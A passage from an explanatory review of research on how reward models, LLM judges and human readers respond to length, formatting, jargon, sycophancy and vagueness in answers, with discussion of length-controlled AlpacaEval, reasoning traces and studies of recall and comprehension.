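Miscalibration is also hard to interpret without a benchmark. A grader that ignored the texts' content and picked the longer one at random 70 percent of the time would disagree with these people in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 percent of pairs on average, so the model's 50 percent disagreement is only slightly better.

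### Five features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied double rewriting to length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Making an answer vaguer changes its claims, so vagueness isn't strictly a surface feature. Changing how far an answer agrees with the user can also change its claims.

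GPT-4o wrote and rewrote all the answers. The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models. To test sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The questions used to test vagueness were about research on language technology. Some of the variation in results between features may therefore be due to the different questions.

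Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 human comparisons, scored the pairs. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose between the versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs and wrote a short justification. They could also declare a tie. Most were paid online workers in the United States and Britain, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expertise. Because the researchers had designed the test, they may have recognised which version was meant to be vague.

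On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of pairs. The table gives a percentage for each feature, or a description in words where Bharadwaj and colleagues state no exact number. The limit for length follows from the average and the other four results.

| Feature | Reward models prefer more of it | People prefer more of it | Reward models' miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
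| Length | 60.1 | 33.7 | under 44 |
| List structure | 89.5 | about the same | about 15 |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 | over 50 |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50 | 40.6 |
| Vagueness | about 61 | much less than models | over 50 |

Models and people agree most on list structure. Both choose the more structured version about nine times in ten, so they would seldom disagree even if their choices in individual pairs were unrelated. The miscalibration would then be 19 percent.

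The reward models choose the version with jargon slightly less than half the time, but more than twice as often as people do. If both chose at random at those rates, they would disagree in 49 percent of pairs, and they actually disagree in more than 50 percent. The reward models' scores are therefore no guide to which technical answers people will like. The scores are a better guide on length, where random choices would produce disagreement in 53 percent of pairs.

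The LLM judges differ most clearly from the reward models on sycophancy. They choose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people choose it in about 50 percent. The judges are most miscalibrated on length and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how much more of a feature one answer has than the other and whether a reader prefers that answer. Averaged over the five features, the correlation is +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. For length alone, it is +0.67 for the model and −0.09 for people.

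Some of the disagreement comes from the people, whose votes produced no majority on 2 to 15 pairs per feature. The published percentages are consistent with leaving those pairs out. For length, the percentage matches 30 of the remaining 89 pairs. With so few pairs, a percentage can easily be off by ten points.

People often disagreed with one another. The study reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random would average 75 percent, while the observed rates were 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for sycophancy. People preferred shorter answers more often than chance would explain, but the majority's choice in any single pair was close to random. Even a model that always chose the shorter version would have had a miscalibration of 33.7 percent. For vagueness, the three researchers' agreement rate was much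 higher, at 85.7 percent.

Some rewrites also changed more than the feature being tested. In the study's example of length, the short answer names three benefits of exercise in ten words. The long one adds jogging and cycling, thirty minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, and says only that people "may" experience the benefits. In the example of vagueness, the specific answer is in prose, but the vague one is a bulleted list with a label on every item. These reward models strongly favour structure, so they may have preferred the vague answer for its list alone.

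The structure pairs are harder to check because the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying mistake.

The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. These answers had not been rewritten to isolate one feature, so the figures may also reflect other differences, such as structured answers being better researched.

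In ordinary comparisons, annotators chose the answer with jargon slightly more often than not, but people comparing rewritten pairs chose it only 20.9 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is easier to notice when it is isolated. Another possible reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, and lose their appeal when both answers show the same expertise. A reward model trained only on ordinary comparisons has little evidence of whether people were rewarding the jargon or the expertise. Rewritten pairs can supply that evidence, and retraining on them reduced the models' skew.

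### What models and readers pick out of ordinary text

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found little support for the idea that models differ from people mainly because they respond to surface features, as the rewriting results might suggest. They studied a different task, choosing the important sentences of a document. Their human data are 2,523 sets of highlights that users of a highlighting service, run by one of the two researchers, made on 120 web documents for their own purposes. Eighteen models from eleven companies ranked the sentences of the same documents by importance, and the top fifth of each ranking counted as that model's choice.

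Position and length complicate this comparison as well. Two readers who both tend to highlight long sentences near the start will overlap even if they have nothing else in common. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore subtract the overlap that position and length would produce. If $A$ and $B$ are two sets of $b$ sentences from the same document, then

$$\text{excess agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B| - E\,|A' \cap B'|}{b}$$

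where $A'$ and $B'$ are random sets in which each sentence has been swapped for one of similar length and position, or kept.

In the median document, each human reader or model picks 14 of 70 sentences. Two human readers have about 4.1 picks in common, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have 8.7. Position and length account for most of the overlap in both cases, leaving an excess of 0.6 sentences for the readers and 2.8 for the models. Those two models are unusually alike, however. The median excess agreement across all 153 pairs of models is 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two human readers. No model agrees with human readers detectably more than another human reader does.

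Part of the gap comes from the procedure. A model's set contains its top choices, while a reader who highlighted too many sentences loses some at random. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe cut the sets of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 the same way, the gap fell from 0.163 to 0.082. Unlike the readers, the models had also been told to rank sentences by importance.

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers compared eleven surface features of sentences that only models chose and sentences that only human readers chose. At first, several features differed between the two groups, including verbs used in definitions, capitalised words, the first person and the number of clauses. Models seemed to prefer an encyclopedic style.

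But the models' sentences were also about 20 characters longer, and a longer sentence has more room for a capital letter or another clause. Among sentences of similar length and position, two features still differed slightly: definitional verbs and opening words such as connectives. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the eleven features tested.

This doesn't rule out every surface preference. Length is itself a surface feature, and the models chose longer sentences. They may also have a modest preference for definitions, because the plausible range for that difference runs from 0.007 to 0.119. But the models still agree with one another after the adjustment for length and position, and the other features tested don't clearly explain where their choices differ from readers'. The models may agree about which content matters, or they may share preferences that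 nobody measured.

The two studies are compatible because they let different things vary. In a rewritten pair, the feature is meant to be the only difference, so even a slight preference for it can decide the outcome. Two sentences in an article also differ in content, and a strong preference about content can easily outweigh a slight one about form. A skew of 89.5 percent for structure therefore means that structure usually decides the verdict when little else differs, not that it explains 89.5 percent of a model's verdicts on ordinary answers.

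Surface features should affect a model reader's choice most when it is choosing among many drafts with nearly the same content, and least when one answer is right and the other is plainly wrong.

The most important limit of the rewriting study is that its human participants only chose which answer they preferred. They didn't have to use an answer, remember it or explain it to someone else. So even when people and reward models both chose the structured version, that doesn't show that structure helped anyone understand the answer. The longer version might also have taught people more even when they preferred the shorter one, just as voters on Planorama often failed to pick the plan that worked better.

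## Length

Extra words can add new information, repeat what the text already says, or show the working behind an answer, and a word count doesn't distinguish between these. Adding "If the light stays dark, try another power socket" to the two-sentence router guide would give the reader something new to do. The sentence "Following these steps carefully will help you reset your router successfully" would only make the guide longer. The writer could also explain how they worked out which button to press and what else they considered, which may help a reader check the advice but isn't needed to press the button.

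Padding, new information and shown working all make an answer longer, but only padding is a surface feature, because the other two add claims. Some of the longer answers in the rewriting study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also contained new claims, so its results for length do not separate a preference for padding from a preference for information.

### Padding and missing content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effects of added length and completeness separately on five LLM judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a copy of the other that broke off early. The bias score is the share of expanded pairs in which a judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so a judge that always declares a tie scores zero.

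Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, which means they favoured the shorter answer by two and six pairs out of fifty, respectively. Chance could easily produce margins that small. All five judges picked the complete answer over the cut-off one in at least 88 percent of pairs.

Soumik concludes that GPT-4o and Claude respond to quality, while the other three models reward length regardless of content. The claim about GPT-4o and Claude needs more testing, because a judge could reject an answer that stops midway for being visibly broken, without noticing what is missing. Removing one important fact from an answer that still looks finished would be a stronger test. Even a judge that is neutral about length can often disagree with people, because people in the rewriting study preferred the shorter version two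 times in three.

### Correcting a score for length

Evaluators have tried to remove the influence of length from scores after judging. The best-known correction is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer could easily change this rate by prompting the model for shorter or longer answers. The baseline model won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still providing the necessary information, and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

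Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. The first step is to fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

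Here $\text{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability, $m$ is the model under test and $b$ is the baseline. The $\theta$ terms represent overall quality. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is the weight of length in $m$'s results. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which may affect the two models differently. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional word has less effect as the difference in length grows.

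The second step deletes the length term and averages over the instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \cdot E_x\big[\text{logistic}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

For example, suppose a model is worse than the baseline, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.5$. Suppose also that its answers are one standard deviation longer, $\phi$ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, the sum is 0.26, and the model wins 57 percent of the time. Without the length term, it would win 38 percent of the time.

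After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 percent with the concise prompt to 51.6 percent with the detailed one. An older GPT-4 with short answers rose twenty places in the ranking, while several open models trained on preference rewards fell eight. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the public votes on Chatbot Arena also measure preference.

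The method can remove credit for useful content that makes answers longer. Suppose a model adds advice about a dark light only when a question calls for it, and the judge rewards the advice. The model then wins more often when its answers are longer, so the regression assigns it a large $\phi$, and deleting the length term also deletes the credit for the advice. A model that pads every answer by about the same amount could lose less credit. Its length term hardly varies between instructions, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of padding from overall quality, and part of the reward for padding can stay in $\theta_m$.

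Dubois and colleagues tested a way to exploit this weakness. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving whole only those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the corrected rate was 25.9 percent because the regression attributed the failures to shortness. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

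Even the ordinary results are ambiguous. After correction for length, the baseline model's concise answers score 41.9 percent, while its usual answers score 50 percent. The correction may be incomplete, or the concise answers may have left out something useful. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplifying assumption. It works well when the extra length is padding, but it would be a poor way to compare two medical answers if only the longer one mentioned a dangerous side effect.

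Public rankings based on human votes have adopted similar corrections. They generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength and calculates the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to this model, each with its own strength. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code for the site's later rankings, includes an example of style-controlled ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

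Other evaluators measure how much length affects scores without adjusting them. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and the judge's score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the models trained for the benchmark but did not score higher. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a judge's bias toward longer answers would stay hidden if those answers were otherwise worse.

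A measure in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) partly avoids that problem by comparing the judge with known preferences:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{preferred answer is longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{preferred answer is shorter}}$$

If a judge agrees with the known preference in 80 percent of pairs where the longer answer is preferred and 60 percent of pairs where the shorter one is, it has a length bias of 20 points. A judge that picks the longer answer only when it is better has no length bias. But if the known preferences come from voters who like long answers, a judge with the same bias will look unbiased.

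### A lesson in finding faults

None of these corrections involves anyone learning from an answer. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used long explanations to teach people how to find a fault efficiently. In the task, an electrical circuit has one broken gate, and the learner can supply power at different points to see whether a bulb lights up. The best first test divides the suspect gates as evenly as possible. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four halves the list either way, while one that separates a single gate from the other seven will probably clear only that gate.

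The learner's score is the information a test can be expected to yield,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of suspects in the smaller group. The even split scores 1 and the split of one and seven scores 0.54. If a circuit allows no even split, the best available test still counts as 1.

A program first learned the strategy from example circuits and expressed it as formal rules. Two language models for code translated the rules into English, and DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined the translations into an explanation. Three LLM judges then scored the explanations on qualities including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. Scoring depth and level of detail encourages longer explanations, although the judges were also told to penalise overly technical texts.

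On two other subjects, a board game and a sorting method, the judges scored explanations from this process higher than short templates that experts had written for earlier studies and that had successfully taught people. The judges could also miss obvious mistakes. One explanation of the circuit task recommended a method that fails on many circuits, yet they scored it 8, 6 and 9. Ai and colleagues therefore checked the top quarter of explanations themselves before choosing one for each of the three lessons.

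The trial compared the generated texts with new expert texts about circuits, which the judges had seen only as reference answers. For the last lesson, the expert text tells the learner in 38 words to note the sizes of the two groups each test would produce and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated text uses more than 300 words, introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and gives the precise rule in brackets about two thirds of the way through.

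Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took very long to answer the questions. Of the rest, 40 taught themselves from practice questions with feedback, 62 also received the generated explanations, and 42 received the expert ones. Everyone then answered fifteen questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well on all three types of question.

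The planned comparison of the three groups found no significant difference on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The expert explanations therefore did no better overall than the generated ones, though with groups of this size the trial could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about half a standard deviation.

Differences appeared only in analyses that Ai and colleagues had not planned in advance. They used performance on the first question to divide the participants into 56 strong starters and 88 weaker ones. For the strong starters, the table gives the advantage of the expert explanations in standard deviations, with the p-value in brackets.

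| Questions | Strong starters included | Expert text against self-teaching | Expert text against generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | All | 1.08 (0.046) | 0.97 (0.038) |
| Ordered lists | Slower readers | 1.35 (0.046) | 1.31 (0.046) |
| Water pipes, hard questions only | Quicker readers | 1.26 (0.052) | 0.93 (0.046) |

These large effects come from small groups. Splitting fifty-six people across three conditions leaves about nineteen in each, and dividing them by reading speed roughly halves that. Some rows also select slow readers and others fast readers, and a search through enough subgroups will usually find some large effect by chance. If the first question came after the lessons, as the description of the procedure suggests, the lessons may have influenced who counted as a strong starter. The pattern is worth testing in a new trial with the subgroup specified beforehand.

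The comparison with self-teaching is firmer. Across the whole trial, the generated explanations brought no detectable gain over self-teaching, and among the strong starters there was no detectable difference on circuits (p = 0.75). Length may not be the reason, because the generated texts also had more headings and invented terms, and their content was sometimes different. In the second lesson, for example, the expert text begins with the gates whose current all flows into the test point, while the generated text begins with gates that receive current only from that point.

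### Explanations for beginners

A beginner may still need more explanation than an expert would write. The 38-word rule is enough for someone who already knows how to compare tests, but a beginner who doesn't know how a test divides the gates can't apply it.

Ai and colleagues cite earlier trials in which explanations improved learning. In one, pictures and text taught people a winning strategy for a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses. In another, a sequence of short explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Across these studies, explanations helped when they were simple enough relative to the task, and did harm when understanding them was harder than solving the problem without them.

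By that standard, the right length depends on the problem. The experts in the circuit trial seem to have written this way. They used about 127 words for the second lesson, which teaches a procedure with several repeated steps, and 38 for the third, which teaches a simple rule. But the earlier trials compared an explanation with none, so they support adding content that learners lack and provide little evidence on whether a long explanation beats a short one. The circuit trial didn't show that long explanations suit beginners better either, since Ai and colleagues report no benefit from either kind of text for the 88 learners who started out weaker. A direct test would give novices the same rule with its intermediate steps, without them, and with padding of the same length in their place.

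### Longer explanations and trust

An explanation can change what people believe even if it teaches them nothing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o was right. In the experiment on length, 179 people read long explanations, short ones, or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the single sentences 9.

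Each model chose its answer before writing the explanation, so a longer explanation was no sign that the answer was right. People still gave higher estimates after long explanations than after short ones, and the lowest after the single sentence. The data were 25 times more likely if estimates differed between long and short explanations than if they did not.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than a single sentence did. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had received the higher estimate of being correct 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with a single sentence, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The data favoured no difference between the two lengths by about four to one.

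This matters because people mostly followed the model. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the explanation, and it matched the model's 82 percent of the time. They were right about as often as the model (51 percent against 52 for GPT-3.5, and 45 against 47 for PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, slightly less than the model's 39 percent. Few of them had specialist knowledge of the subjects, so experts might be harder to sway.

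But experts also tend to pick longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers written by language models. More than 736 clinicians chose between the answers without knowing which model had written each one, and the answers they chose were longer on average. The clinicians also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2.

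In about 5,160 comparisons with full ratings, the clinician rated the chosen answer as more harmless than the rejected one 54 percent of the time, equally harmless 42 percent and more harmful 4 percent. These ratings are more favourable than the title, which suggests that the winners were no safer. The chosen answer was also rated more accurate in 61 percent of comparisons and less accurate in 2 percent. However, the same person made the choices and gave the ratings, which may have made them agree more often.

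The longer answers in the collection failed more often. Clinicians rated 50 percent of them negatively for harmlessness, compared with 23 percent of the shorter ones. But the models had not all answered the same questions, and answers to long case descriptions, which are probably harder, also failed more often. Difficult cases may produce both longer answers and more failures.

Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 versus 0.551, where 0 means no improvement over chance). They call the first three features a "surface signal", but clarity and completeness were clinicians' ratings, and a complete answer may contain a warning that an incomplete one lacks. The comparison therefore can't show how much length alone contributed.

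### Working as training material

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at great length. This text, called a reasoning trace, is also used to train smaller "student" models. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares the effect of traces on student models with what people think of the traces.

The questions were about events that overlap in time, such as where else a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, wrote long traces, and the researchers kept those that ended in a correct answer. GPT-4o mini turned them into summaries and explanations written after the fact. According to *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a shorter report on the same study, the summaries were limited to 100 words. A program wrote a fourth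 kind of trace, which only names the type of overlap and quotes the relevant fact.

Training on the full R1 traces gave the most accurate answers for three of the four student models, all but Qwen3-8B. Of the four kinds of trace, the short ones from the program gave the worst results. Comparing the full traces with their summaries is the closest thing to a test of length, but the summaries also omit false starts and checks that a student might learn from. Students that imitate long traces probably also write more before answering, which gives them more computation for each question.

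How much a trace helps a student model doesn't depend reliably on whether the trace is correct. Qwen3-1.7B answered 60 percent of these questions correctly after training on answers alone, 53 percent when the training data also included short correct traces, and 64 percent when it included short false ones. A trace can evidently improve a student without being a good explanation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the false traces gave the lowest result, at 79 percent against 82 for the correct ones.

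One hundred people rated the traces on scales from 1 to 5, with 25 people rating each kind. The R1 traces scored 3.31 for helping readers understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.53 for the summaries and 4.86 for the program's traces. The R1 traces were also the most mentally demanding to read, scoring 4.65, while the other kinds scored between 2.31 and 2.92.

These results are only ratings. Nobody had to use a trace to answer a question or find an error in one, and votes on Planorama poorly predicted which plans worked. A long trace might be unpleasant to read but still reveal a mistake that a summary hides. Bhambri and colleagues recommend that developers train student models on whatever trace works best and write a separate explanation for people. The ratings suggest that people would welcome a summary, but nobody has tested whether it would help them catch a wrong answer.

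## Lists, headings and other formatting

Long chatbot answers often have bullets, bold labels and headings. These are examples of *formatting*, the visible marking of a text's parts, which also includes numbering, tables and emojis. *Organisation* is the order and grouping of the ideas. Shuffling the twelve router bullets would ruin their organisation without changing their formatting. The two-sentence version is well organised and has no formatting.

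The two are easy to confuse because writers often drop connecting words when they turn prose into a list. Take this (invented) argument about a router that keeps restarting:

> The router restarts every evening because it overheats. It overheats only when the cabinet door is closed, so leaving the door open should stop the restarts, even though the router is old.

A typical bulleted version would be:

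- Router restarts every evening
- Overheating
- Cabinet door closed
- Leave door open
- Router is old

The bullets still mention the heat, the door and the router's age, but they no longer say which of these causes the restarts. Somebody reading them might reasonably buy a new router. Since the causal claims are gone, this is more than a surface change. A list can also keep them:

- The router restarts every evening because it overheats.
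- It overheats only when the cabinet door is closed.
- So leaving the door open should stop the restarts, even though the router is old.

This version differs from the prose only in layout, so comparing the two would test formatting alone. Reading researchers make a similar distinction. *Construction of Cognitive Maps to Improve Reading Performance by Text Signaling*, for example, separates "physical" signals, such as bold type and underlining, from "verbal" ones.

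### Preferences for formatted answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained one kind of formatting and removed it, making 200 pairs for each kind. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half. GPT-4 Turbo acted as an LLM judge. The others are open models trained on preference data. For Zephyr, a chatbot, the researchers calculated a score from the probabilities it gives to an answer's words.

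| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 58 |

An indifferent model would usually score between 43 and 57. Six of the seven models clearly prefer bold type, but the models differ on emojis, so a model that rewards one kind of formatting may penalize another. Correcting a model for some biases can strengthen others. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases other than formatting, prefers lists more strongly than the original does.

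These figures may overstate the preference, because the researchers edited only the unformatted version in each pair. An answer written as a list may read badly without its list markers, and a judge could mark it down for that. Removing a link can also remove a source, which is part of the content. Rewriting both versions, as Reber and colleagues do, would reduce the first problem but not the second.

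Judges from 2025 also favour formatting. Soumik gave his five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. He scored the judges as he did for length, with a positive score meaning a preference for markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for markdown than for length. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to +0.60 and Claude's to +0.49.

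It is unclear whether the newest judges still have this preference. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for nine known biases. The 2026 models hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The tests included padding, fake citations and emotional tone, but not formatting.

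### Where people and models agree

In the rewriting study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people and reward models both chose the more structured answer about 90 percent of the time, and disagreed on only about 15 percent of pairs. In Soumik's study, by contrast, two human annotators preferred markdown only 57 percent of the time on 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. With so few pairs, the 57 percent figure could be off by nearly 20 points, but even then it would be well below the 90 percent that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

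The material may explain part of the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate structure with an answer that names three benefits of exercise and a second version that numbers them. A list suits these benefits well because they are separate items of the same kind. An answer explaining why exercise lowers blood pressure would have to connect its sentences, and people might like it less as a list. The questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena, and many may have answers that are easy to list. Two annotators may also have unusual tastes.

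Zhang and colleagues report that both people and GPT-4 tend to choose answers with more bold type and lists. GPT-4's preference is stronger, and only GPT-4 also favors emojis and links. These results don't settle whether GPT-4 rewards formatting more than people do, because people and GPT-4 judged different collections of answers, and the answers differed in much besides formatting.

Models and people agree closely on structure, so for some kinds of question, a model that rewards lists will rarely choose differently from people. This agreement doesn't show that lists help readers. It also doesn't independently confirm people's choices, because reward models learn from such choices.

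People can be indifferent to a layout that lets them find things faster, and they can like one that hides the reasons for a claim. So the choices Soumik's annotators made don't establish his conclusions that the judges are biased and that markdown has no real advantage in readability.

### Layout and model task success

A model's performance on a task can depend on layout details that few people would care about. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts containing a few worked examples and changed their formatting without changing their meaning. Llama 2 13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 points. Formats that worked well for one model were only slightly more likely to work well for another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between examples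 can shift accuracy by 30 points.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyses 140,000 answers by four models to questions presented in five formats. Much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from whether a program could extract an answer from the model's output. A model can understand a question and solve it but still get no credit because it put the solution somewhere the program didn't check.

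*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether models do better with formatted instructions. It gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once, such as word counts and required words. The rules were written as markdown, as plain text with the markup removed, as prose or as a table. No model did reliably better with markdown, and one did better with plain text. With 80 or more rules, no model followed all of them in any format.

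In a second experiment, Eliav had the models look up facts in an invented encyclopedia, again in four formats. When the text was short enough, format hardly mattered because the models found nearly everything. It mattered much more near the limit of what a model could handle. At 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one model's accuracy was 48 points higher with its best format than with its worst. But the best format for one model and length could be the worst for another. This is a preprint by a single researcher, so the result needs repeating. It still suggests that LLM judges' preference for markdown does not predict whether markdown will help a model use a text.

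Labels seem more useful when a model has to shorten a text. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) took sixty claims and gave the standing of each, such as how certain it was, either in a labelled field or in a sentence with the same content. An invented example would be the field "Status: unconfirmed" and the sentence "Nobody has confirmed this yet." When compressing the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the claim's standing in 30.3 percent of cases with the field and 14.4 percent with the sentence. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 percent.

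The advantage appeared only when space was tight. An earlier attempt used single notes averaging 60 characters. The model's compressed versions were longer, at 90 characters, so it didn't have to drop anything and the format made no difference. A label may make it easier to see that a piece of information is separate and worth keeping. This might also help busy human readers, but the experiment didn't test any.

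Some layouts that cause models trouble hardly affect people. In *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations* (2024), three graduate students classified texts in their original form and with parts set vertically. Their accuracy differed by only 0.33 percentage points, while the models had difficulty with the vertical text. Three students are too few to rule out a small effect on people, and the layout is unusual, but the result shows why a model's success with a format can't replace a test on people.

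### What people remember and find

Experiments on people have mostly used texts by human writers. Setting a list apart from the surrounding text seems to help people remember and find its items. Seki's *Using Lists to Improve Text Access* compared lists that put each item on its own line with lists run into a paragraph. Readers remembered the separated lists better. They also understood them faster, because they could go back to a single item instead of rereading the list in order.

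But bullets can also make people remember less of the rest of the text. A series of five experiments presented the same items in health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes, either as bullets or in a paragraph. In three of the experiments, people recalled the bulleted items better, although the advantage was smaller when the items were of different kinds. In two, they recalled less of the text around the list. People also rated the bulleted text more highly in two of them. A reader who skims the bullets and skips the paragraph that explains when they apply may therefore like the text but be misinformed by it.

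Headings can help too. In one experiment, a physician gave 98 university students 28 pieces of information. For 57 of the students, the physician divided the information into "chapters" and announced each with a heading. These students recalled 8.1 items on average, compared with 5.7 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also rated the information easier to understand (8.0 against 6.1). The gain may be due to the division into chapters as much as to the headings. Even with both, the students forgot about 20 of the 28 items, so cutting the less important ones might have helped more than any formatting.

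The position of information on a website can also affect what readers remember. More than 5,000 people with high cholesterol or allergies viewed a site for a fictional drug. They recalled fewer of its risks when these were on a linked page than when they were at the bottom of the homepage. A notice directly above the risk information, pointing it out, had little effect. Moving a warning to another page changes the site's organisation, and bold type cannot help readers who don't open that page.

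Putting bullets on every line may even hinder readers. A call centre that wanted its staff to find answers faster prompted experiments on how a document's layout affects search. Participants read more fluently and searched faster when they had first read unformatted text, while text with bullets throughout disrupted their reading. A likely reason is that bullets help by making some lines stand out, which they can't do when every line has one.

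### What people understand

Remembering the points of an argument is different from understanding how they fit together. The prose about the overheating router differs from the bare bullets in its connectives and its layout, and *Establishing coherence in schoolbook texts* (van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and Sanders, 2014) tested both differences. Secondary-school students read history texts with or without connectives such as "because" and "so", and either as continuous text or with every sentence on a new line.

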